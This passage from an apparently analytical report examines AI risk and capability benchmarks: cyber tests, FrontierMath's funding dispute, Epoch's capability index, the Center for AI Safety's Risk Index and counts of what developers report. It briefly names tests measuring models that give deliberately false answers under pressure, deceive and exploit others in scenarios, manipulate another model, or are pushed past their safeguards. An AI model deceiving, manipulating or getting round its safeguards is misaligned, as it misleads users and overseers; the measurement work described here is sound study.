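| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The increase is large, but the difficulty ratings look doubtful. Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". In the original Cybench trial, by contrast, human solving time almost perfectly separated the challenges models could solve from those they couldn't. Irregular itself says that a single predicted score can be wrong and that readers should look at the whole suite.

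The real systems also change. Companies repair faults and details of others become public, so the same challenge may be harder or easier a few months later. Irregular deals with this by using a fixed, dated "snapshot" of the benchmark, and says testers should compare models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. It used one snapshot for Sol and Astra, but does not say whether it tested them at the same time.

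Irregular has published mainly the design and the results. It gives scores by difficulty and describes three of the faults that Astra found, in general terms because the affected products may still contain them. It has promised a fuller report on the challenges and the scoring. Publishing the challenges in full would be hard to justify while some of them lead to unrepaired faults in widely used software. This constraint didn't apply to Cybench, which used old competition puzzles.

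Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, which it defines by what a model can do to hardened systems without human help. Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI says it combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments to make the decision.

### A secret benchmark in the United States

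On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop, within 60 days, a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it offers the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they are free to share very little.

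This kind of threshold ties a benchmark to an official decision more directly than Cybench's builders managed to, but outsiders cannot examine the questions or dispute where the threshold is set. It is also unclear which companies are taking part. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme, but that its deputy director did not name the companies.

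The US institute may have published less at the same time. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In July, AISI still published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Because Kimi K3 is Chinese, the assessment is little evidence of how freely CAISI can report on American models.

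### How much of the form came from Cybench

AISI and OpenAI had already used hacking competitions to test AI models before Cybench, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged, and the categories that Anthropic shares with Cybench are the usual ones in such competitions. The Stanford group contributed a test of this kind that anybody could run, with difficulty ratings based on human performance. Anthropic included Cybench in its reports alongside private tests that outsiders could not check.

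Developers continued to report cybersecurity benchmarks after Cybench was saturated. In its Mythos Preview report, Anthropic called Cybench uninformative and also gave a CyberGym score. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on another set of cybersecurity benchmarks in May, although by then it listed its cyber tests separately from those it runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI still counted public benchmarks among its evidence about Astra. This suggests that developers find public scores useful enough to replace a benchmark when it stops being informative, which gives people who build new benchmarks a chance to have them adopted, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

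The private tests also keep some of this design. AISI describes a cyber range by the hours a human would need to complete it, and Irregular hides a flag in each challenge and gives credit for partial progress. These practices probably come more from hacking competitions than from Stanford's work.

Outsiders can no longer repeat the most informative tests, and university groups may struggle to change that. Zhang and colleagues built Cybench from challenges that competition organisers had already published with detailed solutions, but Irregular needs racks of phones and routers that it can reset after every run. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy test, with help from a specialist company and a government security agency, and the first models to solve it did so every time.

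## General capability benchmarks and public scoreboards

Most well-known AI benchmarks test mathematics, coding or academic knowledge rather than skills related to weapons or hacking. Developers quote the scores when they launch a model. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety build some of these benchmarks. Both also publish scoreboards that rank models from many companies, and these rankings can affect a model's reputation regardless of what its developer reports.

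### Two very hard exams

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. It keeps nearly all of them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

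Fortune (2025) reports that early models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%, by Epoch's figures, and that OpenAI's o3 scored slightly over 25% in the company's own demonstration in December 2024. Epoch then added Tier 4, 50 problems written as short research projects, and thought AI might not solve some of them for decades. In July 2025, Epoch found that xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. By May 2026, a Google system had solved 23 of the 48 private problems (48%), according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98%, little more than a year after Tier 4 came out.

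Progress was fast, but these scores don't come from the same test. Google's system had no limit on how much text it could generate, whereas Epoch's standard set-up stops a model at one million tokens. Many of the problems were also faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so errors had affected 42% of the original 350. Older scores may therefore be too low. For example, Epoch found in January 2026 that its grader was rejecting correct answers that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave to one problem.

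The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which had built WMDP together, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. The benchmark has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, many attracted by a $500,000 prize pool or by co-authorship of the paper. Most questions require a short exact answer, and another AI model marks the answers.

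Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first tried their questions on leading models, and the organisers rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which went to human reviewers. The first scores were low partly because of this filtering. GPT-4o got 2.7% right and o1 got 8.0%, while o3-mini, tested only on the questions without images, got 13.4%. Phan and colleagues warned readers not to make much of small changes near zero, and thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

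Phan and colleagues banned questions about weapons of mass destruction from Humanity's Last Exam, so it can't serve as a proxy measure of hazardous capabilities. They wanted to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for AI progress, and acknowledged that even a high score wouldn't show that a model could do research on its own.

Developers evidently want good scores on tests like these. OpenAI used FrontierMath to present both o3 and Astra. Google let Epoch enter the Tier 4 problems into Google's system without the system's developers seeing them, and xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4. Benchmark builders clearly influence how companies present their progress. Any influence on risk reporting is less direct, for example when a developer uses general benchmark scores to decide whether a new model needs more expensive safety tests.

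### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, but the public didn't know this when Epoch announced the benchmark. Epoch had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss their work by email. Many of them assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI unveiled o3, Epoch published a new version of its FrontierMath paper, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors still didn't know about the funding, and passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Fortune attributes the complaint to an Epoch contractor.

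Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the funder or this access until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the material, but only verbally.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had asked to disclose OpenAI's involvement before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did not prevent Epoch from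 telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but Epoch told only some of them, without naming the company.

Epoch's main safeguard was a held-out set of problems for checking OpenAI's claims, but the set was unfinished when OpenAI announced its 25% score. Epoch's staff described the set inconsistently. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed and said OpenAI had not seen it, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Glazer as saying he believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on the new set. Epoch AI later said it was finalising 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

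The obvious worry was that a company with the problems and solutions would train on the answers. Commenters on the LessWrong post also pointed out that it could run the test as often as it liked during development and keep whichever changes raised the score, gaining an advantage without breaking a promise not to train on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but outsiders had no way to check this.

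Epoch's tests did not reproduce the o3 score. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that by September 2025 no model had reached 25% in Epoch's results. GPT-5 scored highest, at 24.83%, and o3 came fifth, behind OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and models from Google and xAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing time, and it tested o3 on a different set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

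Tier 4 provides a more direct check of whether OpenAI's access to problems helped its models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld set. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI has, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. With only eight solved problems, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is mildly reassuring.

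The dispute was mostly about how independently Epoch could act from its funder, OpenAI. None of this shows that OpenAI gained an unfair advantage. Epoch could publish whatever results it found, including an o3 score below OpenAI's, and it later disclosed the errors in its own problems. But OpenAI owned the questions, was the only developer able to run them privately, and controlled when the public learned of its role. A benchmark with a published method and a respected author can still give one of the companies it ranks privileges that the others lack.

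Epoch has handled later payments more openly. It disclosed that xAI had paid for the Grok 4 evaluation and supplied computing credits, and it published the 2% score anyway. It signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind Epoch's capability index, as stated on the paper's first page. Three of the companies whose models Epoch ranks have now paid for some of its work, which is a reason for caution even when the payments are disclosed.

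### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks often saturate within a year or two, and testers rarely run the same set on every model, so an old model and a new one may have no informative test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch uses their method for its Capabilities Index and rescales the numbers to make them easier to read.

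Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The formula for a model's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = slope × (capability − difficulty)

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point, and it is lower when a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

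Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated both from 1,324 published scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to find the values that best reproduced those scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. They gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

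On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. For WinoGrande, x is 1 × (2.65 − 0) = 2.65, and the expected score is about 93%. The table compares this with an invented harder benchmark that has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. There, x would be 4 × (2.65 − 2.5) = 0.6, and GPT-5's expected score would be 65%.

| Model | Estimated capability | Expected score on WinoGrande | Expected score on the invented benchmark |
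|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 88% | 11% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

GPT-5 scores only 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on the easy test, WinoGrande, but 62 points higher on the hard one. A reader who saw only the WinoGrande scores could easily conclude that progress had almost stopped.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

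Epoch's index of 38 benchmarks doesn't include WMDP, LAB-Bench or the Virology Capabilities Test, and its only hacking test is Cybench. A rise in the index is therefore, at most, indirect evidence that a model has become more dangerous. The distinction between risk and general capability benchmarks is also loose, since Anthropic reported Cybench as evidence of cyber risk and Epoch counts it towards general ability.

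The index could be more useful for safety as a check on the overall pace of progress, particularly if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But the method raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. In the historical data, they found that progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of their threshold for an acceleration. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

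SecureBio applies the same method to a single risk domain. Its Bio Capabilities Index, launched in 2026, combines results on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and newer ones such as ABC-Bench, in which the model works as an agent. SecureBio runs each test with the same configuration for every model, whereas some of Epoch's data come from outside testers with different set-ups. The biology index should therefore give fairer comparisons, and its subject is closer to what a safety framework covers.

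### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety launched a dashboard in late 2025 with one ranking for text abilities, one for vision and one for risk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* says that the Center tests the models itself, so differences between companies' set-ups don't distort the rankings. Its Risk Index averages six tests into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. These were the tests at launch:

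| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | How useful the model is on biology questions that have both benign and harmful uses |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | How far the model's confidence differs from its accuracy |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes the model give deliberately false answers |
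| Machiavelli | Whether the model deceives and exploits others in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Whether the model takes harmful actions in text adventure games |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 33.6, and the Center called it the safest frontier model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the rankings for text and vision but came ninth on risk.

These tests mostly measure how a model behaves, and none directly measures whether it can break into a computer network. Claude Opus 4.5's high score on Cybench therefore does not affect its place in this ranking. A well-behaved model with dangerous skills could look safe here, even though those skills might require a response under its developer's safety framework. The calibration test is also an odd fit, because a model that is always confident will improve its score just by getting more answers right.

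The Center gives all six tests equal weight. Suppose model A scores 80 on the biology test and 20 on each of the others, while model B scores 10 on biology and 40 on each of the others.

| | Biology | Each of the other five | Average with equal weights | Average if biology counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 35 | 25 |

With equal weights, A looks safer even though it is far more willing to help with sensitive biology. B overtakes it if biology's weight rises from 17%, its equal share, to more than about 22%. Someone mainly worried about pandemics would surely give biology more than that, while someone worried about deceptive AI might reasonably give it less. Equal weighting is not neutral, because it gives a harmful move in a text adventure at least as much weight as help with a dangerous virus.

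Weighting the tests equally doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking either. If models range from 5 to 90 on one test and from 40 to 50 on another, the first test will largely determine the models' order. Readers would do better to look at the six separate scores, especially when two models are close together.

### Testing models without the developer's help

Outsiders can run public benchmarks on released models without a contract, so they can partly fill the gaps in developers' reports. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published biology results for models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. By Ho and Berg's count, these were three of the four developers that had published no biology results of their own. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from seven developers, and anyone can download 13 of the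 models.

The laboratory first measured general ability with public benchmarks in coding, mathematics and other subjects, reusing existing leaderboard results where it could. It then assessed seven risk areas, including cyber offence, biology and chemistry, persuasion, and self-replication. It rated models green (manageable risk), yellow (stronger safeguards required) or red (development or deployment should halt). No model was rated red. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory couldn't rule out a yellow rating for most models, and said a firmer conclusion would require detailed work on how an attack might happen.

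Outside testers also choose what to cover. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, assesses only five areas and omits biology, chemistry and collusion between AI agents. It still covers persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in its own framework in 2025.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, has monitored a wider group of companies. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including xAI and DeepSeek, and four domains: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It used many of the tests discussed above, among them WMDP, LAB-Bench, Cybench and MASK. Unlike the Center for AI Safety, Concordia combines tests of dangerous abilities with tests of safeguards, so a capable model can still receive a low risk score if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

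The safeguards were often poor. Only 40% of the models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than half. A customer or regulator could learn this without waiting for a developer to publish anything.

Concordia's capability scores may be too low. Its best Cybench result was 40%, whereas Anthropic reported 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a few months later. The newer model was probably better, but Anthropic may also have allowed more attempts or used better software. Outsiders testing many models on a limited budget are unlikely to get the best performance from each.

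These two assessments are less independent of each other than they look, because Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia jointly wrote the framework behind the laboratory's report. Concordia has also worked directly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that builds AI models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI. This collaboration would be a conflict of interest if Concordia later rated Z.AI's models.

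The collaboration is still the clearest sign here of an outside monitor influencing a developer's approach to risk, though there is no evidence that Z.AI agreed to it because of a benchmark score. As with Anthropic and ARC Evals in 2023, the more visible influence came from working with the company.

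## What counts of developers' reports show

Several groups have counted the tests in developers' model reports, and their results seem to conflict mostly because they counted different things. By one count, benchmarks made up 80% of Google DeepMind's biology testing. By another, developers hardly report safety benchmarks at all.

### Small numbers behind the biology percentages

The percentages from Ho and Berg are based on one model report per company. Anthropic's 40% is four out of ten evaluations, OpenAI's 50% is two out of four, and Google DeepMind's 80% is four out of five. If OpenAI had left out one of its two benchmarks, its share would have dropped to a third.

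The shares also depend on how benchmarks are defined and how evaluations are counted. Ho and Berg counted a test as a benchmark only if it had closed questions and was marked automatically. They also counted the four LAB-Bench categories that Anthropic ran as one evaluation. Counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to seven out of thirteen, or 54%. Including an automatically marked OpenAI test with open-ended answers would raise OpenAI's share to 75%.

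Some of these benchmarks are private, so the percentages don't measure reliance on outside benchmark builders. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the biology tests for the same models. Its list lets readers identify the tests that use one of the three main public benchmarks.

| Model report (2025) | Biology evaluations | Benchmarks, by Ho and Berg's definition | Evaluations using the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench or WMDP |
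|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | At least 3 |

Anthropic reported the most tests and relied least on public ones. Three reports are too few to establish a pattern, but public tests are easy to run, so a company that puts little effort into biology testing could appear, by this measure, to be the one benchmark builders influence most.

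The level of detail also varies between a company's reports, so a single report is a poor guide to its usual practice. Anthropic described its biology tests in several paragraphs of the Claude 3 model report and in more than ten pages of the Claude 4 report fifteen months later. OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini appears to be much shorter than its sections for o1 and o3-mini.

### The AI Index's nearly empty table

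Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, instead starts with two fixed lists of nine benchmarks and checks whether the developers of seven well-known models reported a result on each. The capability list includes tests of academic knowledge, mathematics and coding. The "responsible AI" list is more mixed and includes WMDP and Cybench as well as BBQ (a test of social bias), SimpleQA (a test of factual accuracy) and MakeMeSay (in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword).

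| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Developers run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, so Stanford HAI does not conclude that they ignore these risks. But they rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks, which would let outsiders compare the models.

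The zeros for Grok 4.1 are wrong, at least in the right-hand column. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, contains scores for WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay. Adding them would raise the total to eight of 63 cells (13%) and put Grok 4.1 level with Claude Opus 4.5. The scores also contradict Stanford HAI's statement that only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that the compilers used another xAI document, such as a launch announcement.

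Correcting this error still leaves the table mostly empty. The choice of benchmarks makes a bigger difference. The list omits the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, although developers use both widely. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported scores on the virology test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and MASK, the honesty test in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, but the table has no cell for any of these results.

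A shorter list of tests comprises WMDP, LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench. In the Winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute recorded which tests eight developers had described for their main models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had each used three of the four, in some version, and OpenAI had used two. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had named none. That makes 11 of 32 possible developer-test pairs, or 34%. Among the five American companies the share is 55%, about the same as in Stanford HAI's capability table.

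This shorter list makes developers' reporting look better than it is, because it consists of benchmarks already known to be popular. Stanford HAI's capability list has the same bias, since it includes tests that the report calls the shared standard, but the responsible AI list does not. A fair comparison would require choosing both lists in the same way. The gap would then probably shrink but not disappear, because several developers publish almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

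The two categories also overlap. Stanford HAI counts SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, as a capability benchmark, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported scores on it as evidence on whether a model could speed up AI research, which they treat as a risk.

### Which benchmarks the four largest American developers named

The next table lists the public benchmarks that the Future of Life Institute found in four developers' reports. All four reports date from 2025, and the companies have since released newer models.

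| Developer | Model and date | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench | Cybench, CyberGym |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench (one part, adapted) | None named |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test (early version), LAB-Bench, WMDP | InterCode-CTF, Hack The Box |
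| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | None named | None named |

The companies have more benchmarks in common for biology than for hacking. Three used the virology test and LAB-Bench, but no two reported the same cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI relied on its own collection of competition challenges and simulated networks. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for weapons risks without giving details, so its blank entries could mean that it used public benchmarks, used private ones or did very little testing.

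Developers' choices had shifted a little since the July 2025 edition. Anthropic's cyber tests now included CyberGym. OpenAI kept using the same two public biology benchmarks but added its own TroubleshootingBench, which covers mistakes from real laboratory work, and an outside evaluation by SecureBio. xAI had published no relevant model report for Grok 3, but it described several public benchmarks for Grok 4.

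There is less evidence for 2026. Anthropic was still reporting CyberGym in April, for Claude Mythos Preview. Google reported WMDP for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Stanford HAI found no Gemini 3 scores on any of its nine responsible AI benchmarks. Google may have dropped WMDP, or it may have published the score in a document that the compilers missed, as they missed xAI's.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June. It reports grades from a panel of seven experts rather than counts. For risk assessment, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grade reflects outside testing, trials with human participants and rewards for reporting flaws, as well as the developers' own capability tests.

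xAI's low grade is instructive, because the company had named more public biology benchmarks than most. The index criticises it for having no data on AI research ability and no procedure that links a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A long list of familiar benchmarks evidently didn't impress the panel much.

Benchmark builders can also affect these grades without the developer's help. The panel considers results from Stanford's safety benchmarks and from the Center for AI Safety under a separate heading for current harms. Others may publish a company's score on a benchmark that the company left out of its own report.

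### One benchmark, three ways of reporting it

All these tables treat a benchmark as either reported or not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what a report should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their checklist includes, for example, how many questions the test has, which version of the model was tested, whether safeguards were active, and how human experts performed. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can instead show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the report.

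The standard concerns the quality of reporting, not of the test itself. Two of its eight authors work at SecureBio, so the organization that built a leading benchmark also helped write the rules for presenting such scores. A count of benchmark names would not capture that kind of influence.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the checklist to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases two analysts scored each benchmark separately, then settled disagreements with a third and invited the companies to object. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria. The seven that no report met included providing sample questions and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

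That total combines the best parts of all three reports, and individual tests did worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of the LAB-Bench protocol questions. Google DeepMind met no more than five of 19 for any test. Some of the missing details are in the benchmark's own paper, but they apply only if the developer ran the test in the standard way.

The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of the problem. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reported results on a version of it. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and it was the only one that didn't give a human baseline. Google DeepMind and OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

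OpenAI also used a single-answer format instead of the multiple-response format that SecureBio recommends. In OpenAI's format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so its report showed no improvement between the two models. When SecureBio later tested them in the recommended format, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so they probably make the industry look better than it was. The comparison is also old, and its authors thought reporting was improving.

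Larger collections of results have similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model.

The data also suggest that outsiders publish most scores on safety benchmarks. The developer was the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of models acting as agents. However, the data come largely from leaderboards and evaluation software, so they could easily miss scores that developers publish only in a long model report.

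### Why developers report some harms and not others

If a public measure were enough to make developers report a harm, their reports should cover social bias well, since the social bias benchmark BBQ came out in 2021, three years before WMDP. Developers can report environmental impact without a benchmark by disclosing their hardware and energy use.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, examined how developers report these and five other social impacts. It scored 186 reports that developers published at a model's release and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation properly.

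Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The method exaggerates that difference because the researchers found most of the outside papers by searching for evaluations of these particular harms. Those papers were almost bound to cover the harms in detail, while a developer's report could score zero on any harm it left out.

The trend within developers' reports is more informative. These are the researchers' quarterly scores, averaged by year and weighted by the number of models:

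| Year of release | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Reporting on environmental cost fell sharply, while reporting on sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence, fell much less. The trend for bias is less clear because its score recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter, but that quarter covers only 11 models.

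Reuel and colleagues found declines within individual companies, so new companies with worse reporting habits entering the sample could explain only some of the change. Meta described its bias testing in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

To find out why, they interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers in September 2025. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. Another said that corporate customers worry about toxic output because it could embarrass them, and that bias is less likely to do so. Sensitive content is also easier to define and measure.

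One commercial developer said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies stay silent about it to avoid looking bad.

Some harms were hard to measure. Interviewees said that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests are scarce, so the existence of the bias benchmark BBQ doesn't mean developers consider the problem solved. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for not reporting environmental impact, because developers used to report it and so evidently knew how.

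Ten anonymous interviews, mostly from Europe and North America, can't show how common each motive is. The researchers also excluded reports from outside bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because those cover biosecurity and similar risks, so the findings apply only indirectly to weapons and hacking. Still, the motives described in the interviews fit the fall in environmental reporting better than a shortage of measures does. A benchmark seems to help most when a company already has a reason to report on the subject, and safety frameworks give companies a reason to report on biology and cybersecurity.

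Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps in developers' reports. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but nobody outside the company can calculate the model's energy use without knowing the hardware and the location of the data centre. Outsiders also need information from the developer to assess the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content. Developers mentioned these conditions in only 8% of their reports.

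### What the counts cannot settle

Counts of reported results don't show why developers ran a test or what they would have reported without the benchmark. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, may have changed how Anthropic and OpenAI measure biological risk, but both companies had already committed to testing for that risk.

The effect of a public benchmark may be easier to see in chemistry. Anthropic's framework covers chemical weapons, but the company ran no chemical evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute's table. Google DeepMind and xAI published chemistry scores, and WMDP is the only chemistry test the table names for either company. Without WMDP's ready-made questions, both might have reported no chemistry results.

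Even here the evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind might have written its own questions if it had needed to, and Anthropic could also have used WMDP but did not. The benchmark made it easy to report on chemistry, but each company still decided whether to do so.

Counts also miss what developers leave out. If a company ran a public benchmark and withheld a score it disliked, its report would look the same as one from a company that never ran the test. Ho and Berg found that xAI said it had "examined utilizing" four biology evaluations but did not say whether it had used them. A count also gives every published score the same weight, whether or not the score affected the decision to release a model.

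## Public benchmarks as release thresholds at xAI

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, proposed using public benchmark scores as conditions for release. It set this out in a draft safety framework in February 2025 and has since published three more frameworks and a series of model reports. Together they make it possible to follow whether the benchmarks affected what the company did.

### The limits in the draft

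xAI's draft lists thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill. The thresholds are all examples, and xAI intended to set the final numbers in a later version. The draft gives a reference score from human experts or an existing model next to each threshold.

The example thresholds for biology were well below what models could already score. The threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test was 15%, while the best model of January 2025 scored 35.4% and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The threshold for the biology part of WMDP was 65%, and GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. If these limits applied to everything a model knew, xAI could hardly have released a competitive model.

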